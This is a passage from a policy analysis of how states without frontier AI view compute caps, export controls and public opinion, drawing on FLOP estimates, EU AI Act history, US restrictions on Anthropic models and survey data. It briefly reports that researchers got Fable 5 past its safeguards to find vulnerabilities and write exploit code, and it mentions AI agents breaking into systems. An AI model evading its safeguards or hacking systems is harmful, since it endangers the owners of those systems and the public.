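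The industrial aim is harder to classify. Mistral has more than 125 corporate clients, and many of them probably care more about running a model on their own premises than about having the strongest one. A cap on the leading developers could even help Mistral by stopping them from pulling further ahead. But a company that builds data centres depends on growing demand for computing, which a pause would reduce. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the most to lose from this, and they would also lose as investors if a pause lowered the value of OpenAI or xAI.

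Only the aim of reaching the frontier conflicts directly with a frontier cap. South Korea's 95% target, for example, rises whenever an American company releases a better model. A cap on everyone would make the target easier to reach, provided the cap was high enough for Korean developers to get there.

### Would a cap bind only the leaders?

One can estimate how much computation a model took from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

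training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves computation. SK Telecom's Korean model A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses about 33 billion for each token, and the formula should count only those.

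| Model | Country and year | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Compared with a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | UAE, 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 times the cap |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland, 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 times the cap |
| A.X K1 | South Korea, 2026 | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | Twice the cap |
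| Sarvam 105B | India, 2026 | About 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7 × 10^23 | Below the cap |

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore restrict many developers besides the leaders. It would rule out a successor to Apertus of the same size, which only a public research project wants to build, and leave Sarvam little room to scale up its models. The existing models could stay in use under MIRI's agreement, but Miotti's treaty would require the Swiss to withdraw theirs.

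Mistral does not publish enough about its training to apply the formula, but its chips allow a rough estimate. If the 13,800 processors it financed in March were no faster than H100s, and it achieved 40% of their peak speed, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two days and take almost three years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. A low cap would therefore stop Mistral almost immediately, while a cap at Grok 4's level would not affect it for years.

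A cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow all four models in the table while restricting leaders such as OpenAI, whose GPT-4 and GPT-5 exceeded it. But no compute cap could allow the Swiss model Apertus and forbid the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot, which is far more capable but took slightly less computation.

A government that expects its national AI programme to grow may oppose a cap that does not yet affect any of its companies, especially if the treaty is permanent. If South Korea's largest model used 2 × 10^24 FLOP in January 2026 and that figure quadrupled every year, it would pass 10^26 in late 2028.

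### The European dispute of 2023

The clearest case of governments defending a young AI industry against rules comes from the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

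Of the three governments, France and Germany each had a prominent AI company to protect. France had Mistral, which was seven months old. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, had been France's digital minister until the year before, and he argued publicly that the planned rules could kill the company. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced a large funding round. Italy had no developer of similar prominence, so protecting a domestic company is a weaker explanation for its position.

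The three governments lost on the main point, because the compromise of December 2023 made documentation a legal duty for general-purpose models. It also required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Open models received partial exemptions, which suited Mistral. Macron complained within days that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented, but France joined the other member states in approving the text in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed those who had defended it as Europe's independent alternative.

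These duties were much milder than a compute cap. If France resisted mandatory testing when a French company might have to pay for it, it would presumably resist a limit on the size of that company's models even more strongly.

Yet Germany and France have moved towards controls since 2023. Germany signed the September 2026 Call, and France hosted the Paris Declaration. Italy's government does not appear on either list of signatories. According to Stanciuc, the companies that signed in Paris include France's Mistral, Germany's Black Forest Labs and Italy's Domyn, so all three countries that opposed binding rules in 2023 had a company among the signatories.

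The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are one likely reason, and the AI Act may be another. Once the Act required European developers to test their models, their governments had little reason to oppose similar duties for American rivals. Germany also had less to defend, because in 2024 Aleph Alpha had given up competing with the largest models.

In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed an open letter asking the EU to postpone important parts of the AI Act for two years. The same month, Mistral agreed to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Together, these suggest that Mistral can accept testing and reporting but wants to keep the burden small.

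### Does a programme predict a government's position?

The table compares the seven programmes with what their governments have signed and done. It covers the signatories of the Call at its launch and the nine states on the Dutch government's copy of the Paris Declaration, dated 10 November. An earlier list had six states and omitted Japan and the United Kingdom.

| State | Main aims | September 2026 Call | Paris Declaration | Other evidence |
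|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Industry, a place at the frontier | No | Yes | Opposed binding EU rules in 2023 |
| United Arab Emirates | Industry, security of supply | Yes | No | Joined a French-led declaration on children's safety |
| South Korea | A place at the frontier, industry | No | No | Its own law has a compute threshold |
| India | Language, security of supply | No | No | Claims a right to develop its own models |
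| Saudi Arabia | Industry, language | No | No | Promotes training centres and AI ethics |
| Japan | Industry, security of supply | No | On the Dutch list of nine, not on the earlier list of six | Leads the Hiroshima AI Process |
| Switzerland | Language, public research | No | No | Will host the 2027 AI summit |

By the earlier Paris list, two of the seven states with a programme signed at least one text (29%), compared with about 19 of the other 183 states behind the frontier (10%). By the Dutch list, the figures are three of the seven (43%) and about 21 of the 183 (11%). States with a programme were therefore more likely to support controls, the opposite of what one would expect if governments were protecting their developers. Wealth could explain much of the difference, because rich countries are more likely to have a programme and to be invited to Paris. Having no national champion did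 not guarantee a signature, since Sweden, Austria and New Zealand were not among the Call's original signatories.

With only seven cases, one more signature would change the result considerably. A missing signature also does not necessarily mean opposition, as Le Monde Informatique warned in September and France showed within two months.

South Korea may be another example. In October its UN ambassador became co-chair of the UN's dialogue on AI governance, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). The same day, South Korean and Japanese officials, including diplomats and staff from industry and science ministries, met in Seoul to discuss frontier AI and AI safety and agreed to keep meeting regularly, according to 春夏冬's *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催 総務・経産・文科などの関係者も出席* (2026).

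South Korea has also passed a law, in force since January 2026, that imposes safety duties for the largest models. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP, about 50 times the computation used to train A.X K1, so the government could regulate the frontier without burdening its own contestants. A government with its own AI programme can most easily support this kind of limit. A better test of Seoul's position would be whether it kept the threshold at 10^26 once a Korean company was about to cross it.

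The Emirates' signature is similar, because the testing in the Call would apply mostly to American models. The country also joined the declaration reported in The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026), but that is likewise little evidence of whether it would accept a cap. Nobody has asked Abu Dhabi to accept an actual pause, which would cost it money as an investor and landlord.

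India fits the theory of self-interest better, but not perfectly. IANS reported that Jaishankar defended each country's right to its own models. But Indian models are smaller than several others in the table, and most limits under discussion would restrict India less than South Korea or France. India seems to object mainly for reasons of status and independence, as it did with the nuclear treaty.

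### An industry lobby or a source of expertise?

A national AI programme could make a government either more or less likely to oppose limits. It creates jobs, companies and investments that a limit might harm, and the companies and their investors have direct access to ministers. It also gives the state access to people who have trained large models, know how they fail and can judge whether a company's safety claims are credible.

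The lobbying explanation fits Europe in 2023 well. It can also explain the Paris signatures, because companies can influence a text by helping to write it. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" first among its areas of consensus and mentions an environment that favours innovation. As Stanciuc pointed out, it contains no shared risk limits, so Mistral could sign it without changing the size of any model it planned to train.

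France's government would also bear some of the cost of a stricter rule. Caisse des Dépôts has committed to buying Mistral's computing capacity for years, and the state investment bank Bpifrance owns shares in the company. These ties make it harder to treat Mistral as an outside lobby whose wishes the government can weigh against safety.

A rough test of the expertise explanation is to look at the ten governments that in November 2024 founded an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that evaluate advanced models. Of the eight members other than the United States and the European Commission, five (Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and Singapore) signed the Call or were on the earlier Paris list. Including the Dutch list adds Britain and Japan, which leaves only South Korea. By either count, the share is higher than among the seven states with AI programmes.

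Membership doesn't prove that expertise changed any government's mind, because governments that already worried about AI were more likely to set up an institute, and the members had been meeting for two years before anyone asked them to sign. Still, Kenya belongs to the network and signed the Call without having a large model of its own. Saudi Arabia has a very large programme, but it was not a founding member and signed neither text. Staff who test models seem to matter more for a government's support than staff who build them.

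Expert staff might also make a government more sceptical of a compute cap. An official who knows that Apertus took more computation to train than Kimi K2.5 can reasonably doubt that computation is the right thing to limit, and may prefer tests of what a model can do. Mistral's lobbyists would have reason to make the same argument, so if France or South Korea objected to a cap, it would be hard to tell whether the government was protecting a company or had understood the problem.

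## How have American controls on chips and models affected trust?

A state that agrees not to train large AI models has to rely on countries that already have them. The United States has twice shown how it might treat such a state. In January 2025 it ranked countries by how many AI chips they could buy, and in June 2026 it barred all foreign citizens, including those of its allies, from two of Anthropic's models. The governments that reacted in June mostly wanted dependable access and more AI of their own. Fewer asked for common rules, and none of those rules would have limited what American companies could build.

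### The three-tier chip rule of 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration published an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Companies in the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, France and South Korea, could buy AI chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Most other countries could each import up to roughly 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. Small orders did not count toward this limit, and a government could raise it by signing a security agreement with Washington.

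The limit was generous for most of them. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in 12 days and Grok 4's in about nine and a half months. The limit would hardly have been an obstacle for Poland, but it would have been a serious one for Saudi Arabia, which wants several hundred thousand chips.

Countries in the middle tier still objected. The rule put ten European Union member states in the top tier and 17, including Poland, in the middle. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk", and should be able to buy chips without limits. Poland's government also protested. India's semiconductor industry association expected little immediate harm but feared that the limit would hold back larger data centres later. Most middle-tier countries probably resented their ranking more than the number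 of chips they were allowed.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Poland could again buy chips without a limit. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still needed licences under older rules, and they negotiated for chips directly with Washington.

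### The order of June 2026

Until 2026, American export controls restricted chips and chip-making tools rather than access to AI itself (AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). The 2025 rule would also have covered the trained parameters of some very large models, but it never took full effect. By several accounts, the June 2026 order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026).

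Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, which could use it to find weaknesses in their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

The directive arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

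The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a White House official told Politico the government had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

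Anthropic disputed that the finding was dangerous. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also told the government that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws. If they were right, the order took a tool away from defenders in Seoul or Paris while attackers could still use similar ones.

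The order did not exempt American allies. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. South Korean agencies and companies had only just joined Glasswing, according to *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026). The EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and minerals, when the order hit Europeans along with everyone else, according to *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

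### When and on what terms access returned

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's foreign members. An update on 1 July announced that access to both models was restored, but did not mention those members.

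Americans had therefore also lost access to the models for two weeks, even though the order was directed only at foreigners. When the government began to relent, American organisations regained access first.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement in return for commitments from Anthropic, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company agreed to search for security risks itself, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models. It also promised American agencies earlier access to important new models, and computing capacity for testing them. In over 99% of cases, a new filter blocks the technique that Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless requests more often.

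Other governments got nothing comparable. The published terms do not require Washington to warn or consult them before another cut-off. Lutnick said the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and OpenAI first released it only to selected partners that the US government had approved (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). An ally that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would have faced the same problem within two weeks.

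### How other governments responded

In its first response, the European Commission accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called this a "shared challenge" and said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. The Commission also concluded that Europe must strengthen its technological sovereignty.

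Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney did not blame Washington. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to learn the lesson and "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Three days after the order, South Korea's science ministry was still checking the facts and was discussing countermeasures, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*.

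Emmanuel Macron gave the fullest response at the G7 summit he hosted in Evian. He said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist". SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that he pleaded with the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and urged democracies to regulate it together. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

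The G7 leaders discussed getting around the order by giving selected "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to the most advanced American models. The White House replied that it was in open communication with its allies and was still addressing the security concerns, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Much like the chip rule, the plan would have ranked countries, presumably with the G7 at the top. That would have suited France, but Kenya, which attended as a guest, could have ended up in a lower tier again.

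At a Pax Silica meeting in Washington in late June, Indian officials also asked for a promise that the United States would not use a "kill switch" to cut off India's access to technology. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, said afterwards that American officials had mentioned that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance." Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, quotes no American official confirming this.

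Even if the Americans said exactly that, the promise covers only technology that India already has, so Washington could keep it and still withhold the next model. Krishnan also said that the Americans were considering reviewing models before release, which would make it easier to withhold one without cutting anyone off. OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) lists an Indian headline from a day later that still described Krishnan as seeking an assurance against abrupt cut-offs.

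| Government | More AI of its own | Dependable access | Common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Wants more technological sovereignty | Wants no discrimination against partners | Calls the risk a shared challenge |
| France | Promises more funding | Asks Washington to share its models | Wants democracies to regulate together |
| Canada | Wants to "build out and diversify" | Says sovereignty requires "unhindered access" | Supports a US-led alliance |
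| India | Had a programme already | Seeks a promise against cut-offs | No reported demand |

### Did the order encourage national programmes?

Within a week of the order, France, Canada and the European Commission all cited it as a reason to build more AI at home. This is good evidence that the order made American supply look less reliable.

There is less evidence that the order changed what these governments did. The Commission had presented its technological sovereignty package earlier in June, and Canada had published its AI strategy the week before the order. Canada had also announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the leading AI companies, according to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). India had chosen 12 companies to build national models earlier in the year, Outlook Business reported. The order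 gave supporters of these programmes a better argument, but Macron's promise is the only one of these reactions that involves new spending. Bertuzzi adds that European capitals were far from agreeing on how much to pay for independence.

Much of the talk of a turning point came from people who do not decide budgets. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, urged European states to prioritize mastering their digital dependencies. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country that depends on others can be "unplugged overnight". In India, commentators proposed a $5 billion fund, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. European researchers disagreed about which direction Europe should take, and some thought it could not compete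 and should secure access through contracts and trade policy, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

Building a national model also solves only part of the problem. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out that no British model could compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Most national programmes run on American chips, which Washington has controlled for much longer than it has controlled models.

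### Did it strengthen the wish for common rules?

The evidence here is thinner. Macron asked for joint regulation among democracies only, which would leave out China and probably many poorer states. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules, and that Canada was in favour. The summit produced nothing binding, and an alliance led by the United States would be unlikely to constrain the United States itself.

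These governments objected to how Washington distributed access. Reportedly, none of them asked American companies to train smaller models or slow down. A treaty guaranteeing them the same models as Americans would have met their objection without limiting frontier AI.

Canada and the Commission signed the September 2026 Call three months after the June order, and France and Canada signed the Paris Declaration in November. The order may have contributed, but the more likely cause is the summer's break-ins by AI agents, which the Call mentions. Pakistan's September warning about pacing as "gatekeeping" could equally be a response to the June order or to years of chip controls.

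The order probably matters more for the kind of limit that governments would accept. Suppose a treaty asked South Korea to stop training large models for ten years in return for access to American ones. If Seoul saw a 1% chance each year that Washington would cut it off, the access would have a 90% chance of lasting all ten years. At 5% a year, that chance falls to 60%. The percentages are invented, but after June 2026 a Korean official would find it harder to defend the lower estimate of the risk. A uniform cap would depend less on American goodwill, because South Korea could keep training its own models up to the limit.

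## Do public hopes and fears about AI explain governments' positions?

Public opinion explains very little of the difference between governments' positions on AI. Among 24 countries behind the frontier surveyed in 2025, governments with more worried citizens were no more likely than the others to have signed the September 2026 Call or the Paris Declaration by December 2026. Most surveys ask how people feel about AI in daily life, which reveals little about whether they would accept a pause or a compute cap.

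### The main surveys

The most detailed results come from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, by phone in most of the rich countries and in person in ten others, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. It also surveyed 5,023 Americans that June. Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally both.

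*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025 with funding from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Of the respondents, 54% were wary of trusting AI, but 72% accepted its use.

In September 2026, two surveys, each covering 37 countries, produced nearly opposite headlines within a week. Pew's headline was *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), and the article also describes pessimism about inequality. Gallup's was *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries.

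Both results can be right. A translator in Warsaw may enjoy using AI and still expect it to take her job, so she would look like an optimist in one survey and a pessimist in the other. Some of Gallup's results, including the finding that majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives, also cover only people who have heard of AI. This leaves out much of the population in a country like Kenya, where 49% told Pew in 2025 that they had heard nothing about AI.

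### Where people are hopeful and where they worry

The table gives the answers to Pew's 2025 question in eight countries, in per cent.

| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 1 |
| Argentina | 39 | 41 | 13 | 6 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 2 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
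| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |

Worry about AI is highest in English-speaking countries and parts of southern Europe. The shares of people who are worried in Australia (49%), Italy (50%) and Greece (47%) are close to the US share. The US share has grown slightly since 2025, to 52% in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. In a poll that GZERO Media (2026) reported in June, Americans and Canadians were the most negative about how AI would affect society.

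People in emerging economies seem more hopeful about AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of them trust it, compared with 39% in advanced economies, and that 84% accept its use, compared with 65%.

Brazil is the clearest exception, since Brazilians are about as worried as Australians. Germans (29% mainly concerned) and Swedes (31%) are less worried than people in most of the countries surveyed. The optimism often attributed to Asia is mostly a lack of worry. In India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea, between 14% and 22% of people were mainly excited, about the same share as in France, Germany and Sweden. South Korea and Israel were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

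### What samples and answering styles do to the results

Part of the gap between rich and poor countries comes from how pollsters find respondents. Gillespie and colleagues, who surveyed people online, report that 80% of people in emerging economies regularly and intentionally use AI. A few months later, Pew's interviewers found that only 46% of Indians and 48% of Kenyans had heard or read anything about it. The online respondents must therefore have been much better connected than the average adult.

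Online surveys in India mostly reach educated people in cities. Ipsos, which runs its annual AI Monitor online, warns that its samples in countries such as India and Brazil are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Such surveys may overstate public enthusiasm for AI, because heavy internet users like it more. In Greece, 20% of people who are online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those who are online less often.

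Online surveys leave out people who are offline, so they can make poorer countries look more hopeful about AI than they are, while hardly affecting the results for Canada or France. Suppose 60% of a country's adults are online, and that 70% of them welcome AI but only 40% of the others do. Then 58% of all adults welcome AI, but an online poll would report 70%. If 95% were online, the same poll would overstate support by less than two points.

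People in some cultures also tend to choose the middle of a scale, while people in others choose the ends or agree with the interviewer. South Koreans (61%) and Japanese (55%) were the most likely to say they felt equally concerned and excited, compared with 36% of Nigerians. This answer could reflect a balanced view or a reluctance to take sides. But national differences remain among people who leaned one way. In this group, 42% of South Koreans leaned towards concern, compared with about 55% of Nigerians and Indians, 70% of the French and 83% of Americans, Canadians and Brazilians.

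A habit of pleasing the interviewer can't fully explain Nigeria's answers either. Only 46% of Nigerians said they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. By comparison, 79% said they trusted the United States and the same share said they trusted China, and those two figures do look like general agreeableness.

### Why countries differ

Income is the usual explanation for differences in public attitudes between countries, but it explains less than the online figures suggest. In Pew's 2025 results, a median of 36% of people are mainly concerned about AI in the 16 high-income countries, compared with 31% in the nine middle-income ones. The median share who are mainly excited is about 16% in both groups. Concern varies far more within each group, from 16% in South Korea to 50% in Italy among high-income countries, and from 19% in India to 48% in Brazil among middle-income ones.

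People might also welcome AI if they expect their economy to grow quickly and everyone to gain. India fits this explanation, but South Korea, where people were the least worried in the survey, is rich and its economy has been growing slowly.

In Pew's 2026 survey, people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). In the United States, 71% expected fewer jobs, the third-highest share of any country (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*). The difference between income groups makes sense if AI threatens office work first, because an accountant in Toronto has more to fear than a farmer in northern Nigeria. But Japan and South Korea also have millions of office workers, and people there were less worried than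 people in most countries in 2025.

**Age.** Older people worry more about AI in most countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 or over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. But age does not explain the differences between countries, because people of the same age feel differently from one country to another. Among adults under 35, 47% of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of Greeks. Young Americans were even more likely to be concerned than Germans aged 50 or over, at 35%, and they are becoming more worried (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

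**Trust in government** explains concern about AI somewhat better. Greeks are the least likely to trust their country to regulate AI (22%) and are among the most worried, while Indians are the most likely to (89%) and are among the least worried. Across all 25 countries, the correlation between trust and concern, calculated from the published percentages, is about −0.5, so trust can account for roughly a quarter of the variation in concern. Canada and Australia do not fit this pattern, since about two-thirds of people there trust their country to regulate AI, yet nearly half are mainly concerned. Attitudes to AI could also affect trust, because someone who likes AI sees less that could go wrong with its regulation.

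People who know AI well tend to like it more. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Across countries, however, concern is somewhat higher where more people have heard a lot about AI (a correlation of about +0.4), so greater familiarity will not necessarily make Indians or Kenyans more enthusiastic.

### Worry is not support for a limit

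Someone in São Paulo who fears losing her job to AI might want retraining, a tax on AI companies or a ban on automated dismissals, none of which would stop a company in California from training a larger model.

Survey questions about regulation are more relevant to whether people support limits on AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people in the 47 countries they surveyed think regulation is necessary and 76% expect international laws. The second figure is probably higher because the two questions were worded differently. Support was highest, at 87%, for laws and fact-checking to combat AI-generated misinformation. People may want all of this without wanting AI companies to slow down.

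In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But people can think AI is developing too fast without supporting any particular remedy.

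Outside the United States and Britain, there is very little evidence on public support for a pause, a ban on superintelligence or a treaty. Finke thinks public support for limiting AI development is plausible in those two countries but notes that data is sparse in most others. The cross-national figures above don't measure support for limits, so they can't show, for example, whether Indians would support a uniform cap. The 26% of Indians who gave no answer to a question about their feelings would probably find a question about FLOP harder.

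A useful poll would also tell respondents what their country would give up. Pollsters could ask half the Brazilian respondents about a uniform cap and the other half about a two-tier rule that favours the United States and China. The difference in support between the two halves would show how much the public minds unequal treatment.

Pew's questions about trust give a hint about who could run a treaty. In the median country, 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 53% trusted the European Union, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% China. The United States and China would each hold a veto under MIRI's proposed agreement. Of the 24 countries behind the frontier in the survey, only Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria had majorities that trusted both. In France, 21% trusted the United States and 17% China, and the survey was taken more than a year before Washington's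 June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

### Opinion and policy compared

In the table, a country's public counts as worried if more than 34% of people, the median for the 25 countries, were mainly concerned about AI in 2025. Opinion and policy agree if a government with a worried public supports some controls on frontier AI, or if a government with a less worried public supports none.

| Country | Mainly concerned | Trust own country to regulate AI | Government's position in 2026 | Do they agree? |
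|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 44% | Rejects international controls | No |
| Brazil | 48% | 36% | Silent on limits | No |
| Canada | 45% | 64% | Signed the Call and the Paris Declaration | Yes |
| Argentina | 39% | 33% | Resists regulation in advance | No |
| France | 35% | 47% | Signed the Paris Declaration | Yes, narrowly |
| Nigeria | 24% | 46% | Resists putting risk first | Yes |
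| India | 19% | 89% | Silent on limits, claims a right to its own models | Yes |
| South Korea | 16% | 55% | Signed neither text, but regulates its largest models at home | Yes, in part |

Government positions match public opinion in five of the eight countries, but this modest link disappears across all 24 countries behind the frontier that Pew surveyed. Of the 11 with a worried public, five governments (45%) signed the Call or are on the Dutch list of Paris signatories, compared with six of the 13 (46%) with a less worried public. Leaving out Japan and Britain, which appear only on the Dutch list, lowers both shares without creating a gap. Italians are as worried as Americans, yet Italy signed neither text. Türkiye and Kenya signed the Call, although their people worry less than most.

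Trust in the United States is more closely related to whether governments signed. In seven of the 24 countries, most people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and only Kenya's government signed among those seven. Ten of the other 17 governments signed. Perhaps governments of countries that trust the United States see less need for international controls, or avoid backing what the US government opposes. But comparing enough survey questions with a list of signatures will produce a pattern like this by chance, so it would need testing on another set of countries.

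The United States is the best-documented case of a government and its public disagreeing about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans think it is very important for their government to keep AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half think it is very important to compete with China, President Trump's stated reason for not slowing down, and that 67% disapprove of how he handles AI. This disapproval may not change policy if voters choose their president for other reasons. But AI may be starting to influence votes, since data centres became an issue in major races before the 2026 midterm elections.

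Even where public opinion and government policy match, one need not have caused the other. Leaders also shape their supporters' views. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, people who support the governing party have more faith in their country's ability to regulate AI, so the 89% in India may reflect the government's popularity more than any judgement about its AI policy. Public opinion and policy can also respond to the same event. Australians who read that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government system might well have become more worried, and the prime minister could react to the same news without being influenced by public opinion.

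The timing makes it even harder to attribute governments' positions to public opinion. Pew interviewed people in early 2025, long before the Call existed. France did not sign the Call in September 2026 but signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, and its voters probably did not change their minds that quickly. Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan signed the Call, though none of their leaders has to win a competitive election.

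## Did money and technology win latecomers over to earlier treaties?

Money helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Promises of nuclear technology and climate finance changed fewer decisions. The money offered under the Protocol covered a cost that officials could estimate, and industry could make substitutes for most of the chemicals. Recipients also shared control of the money, and countries that stayed out of the treaty risked losing trade.

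### Why China and India stayed out of the ozone treaty

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, make foam and clean electronics. CFCs are cheap and do not burn, but in the upper atmosphere they break down the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, notes that rich countries then had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88% of its CFCs.

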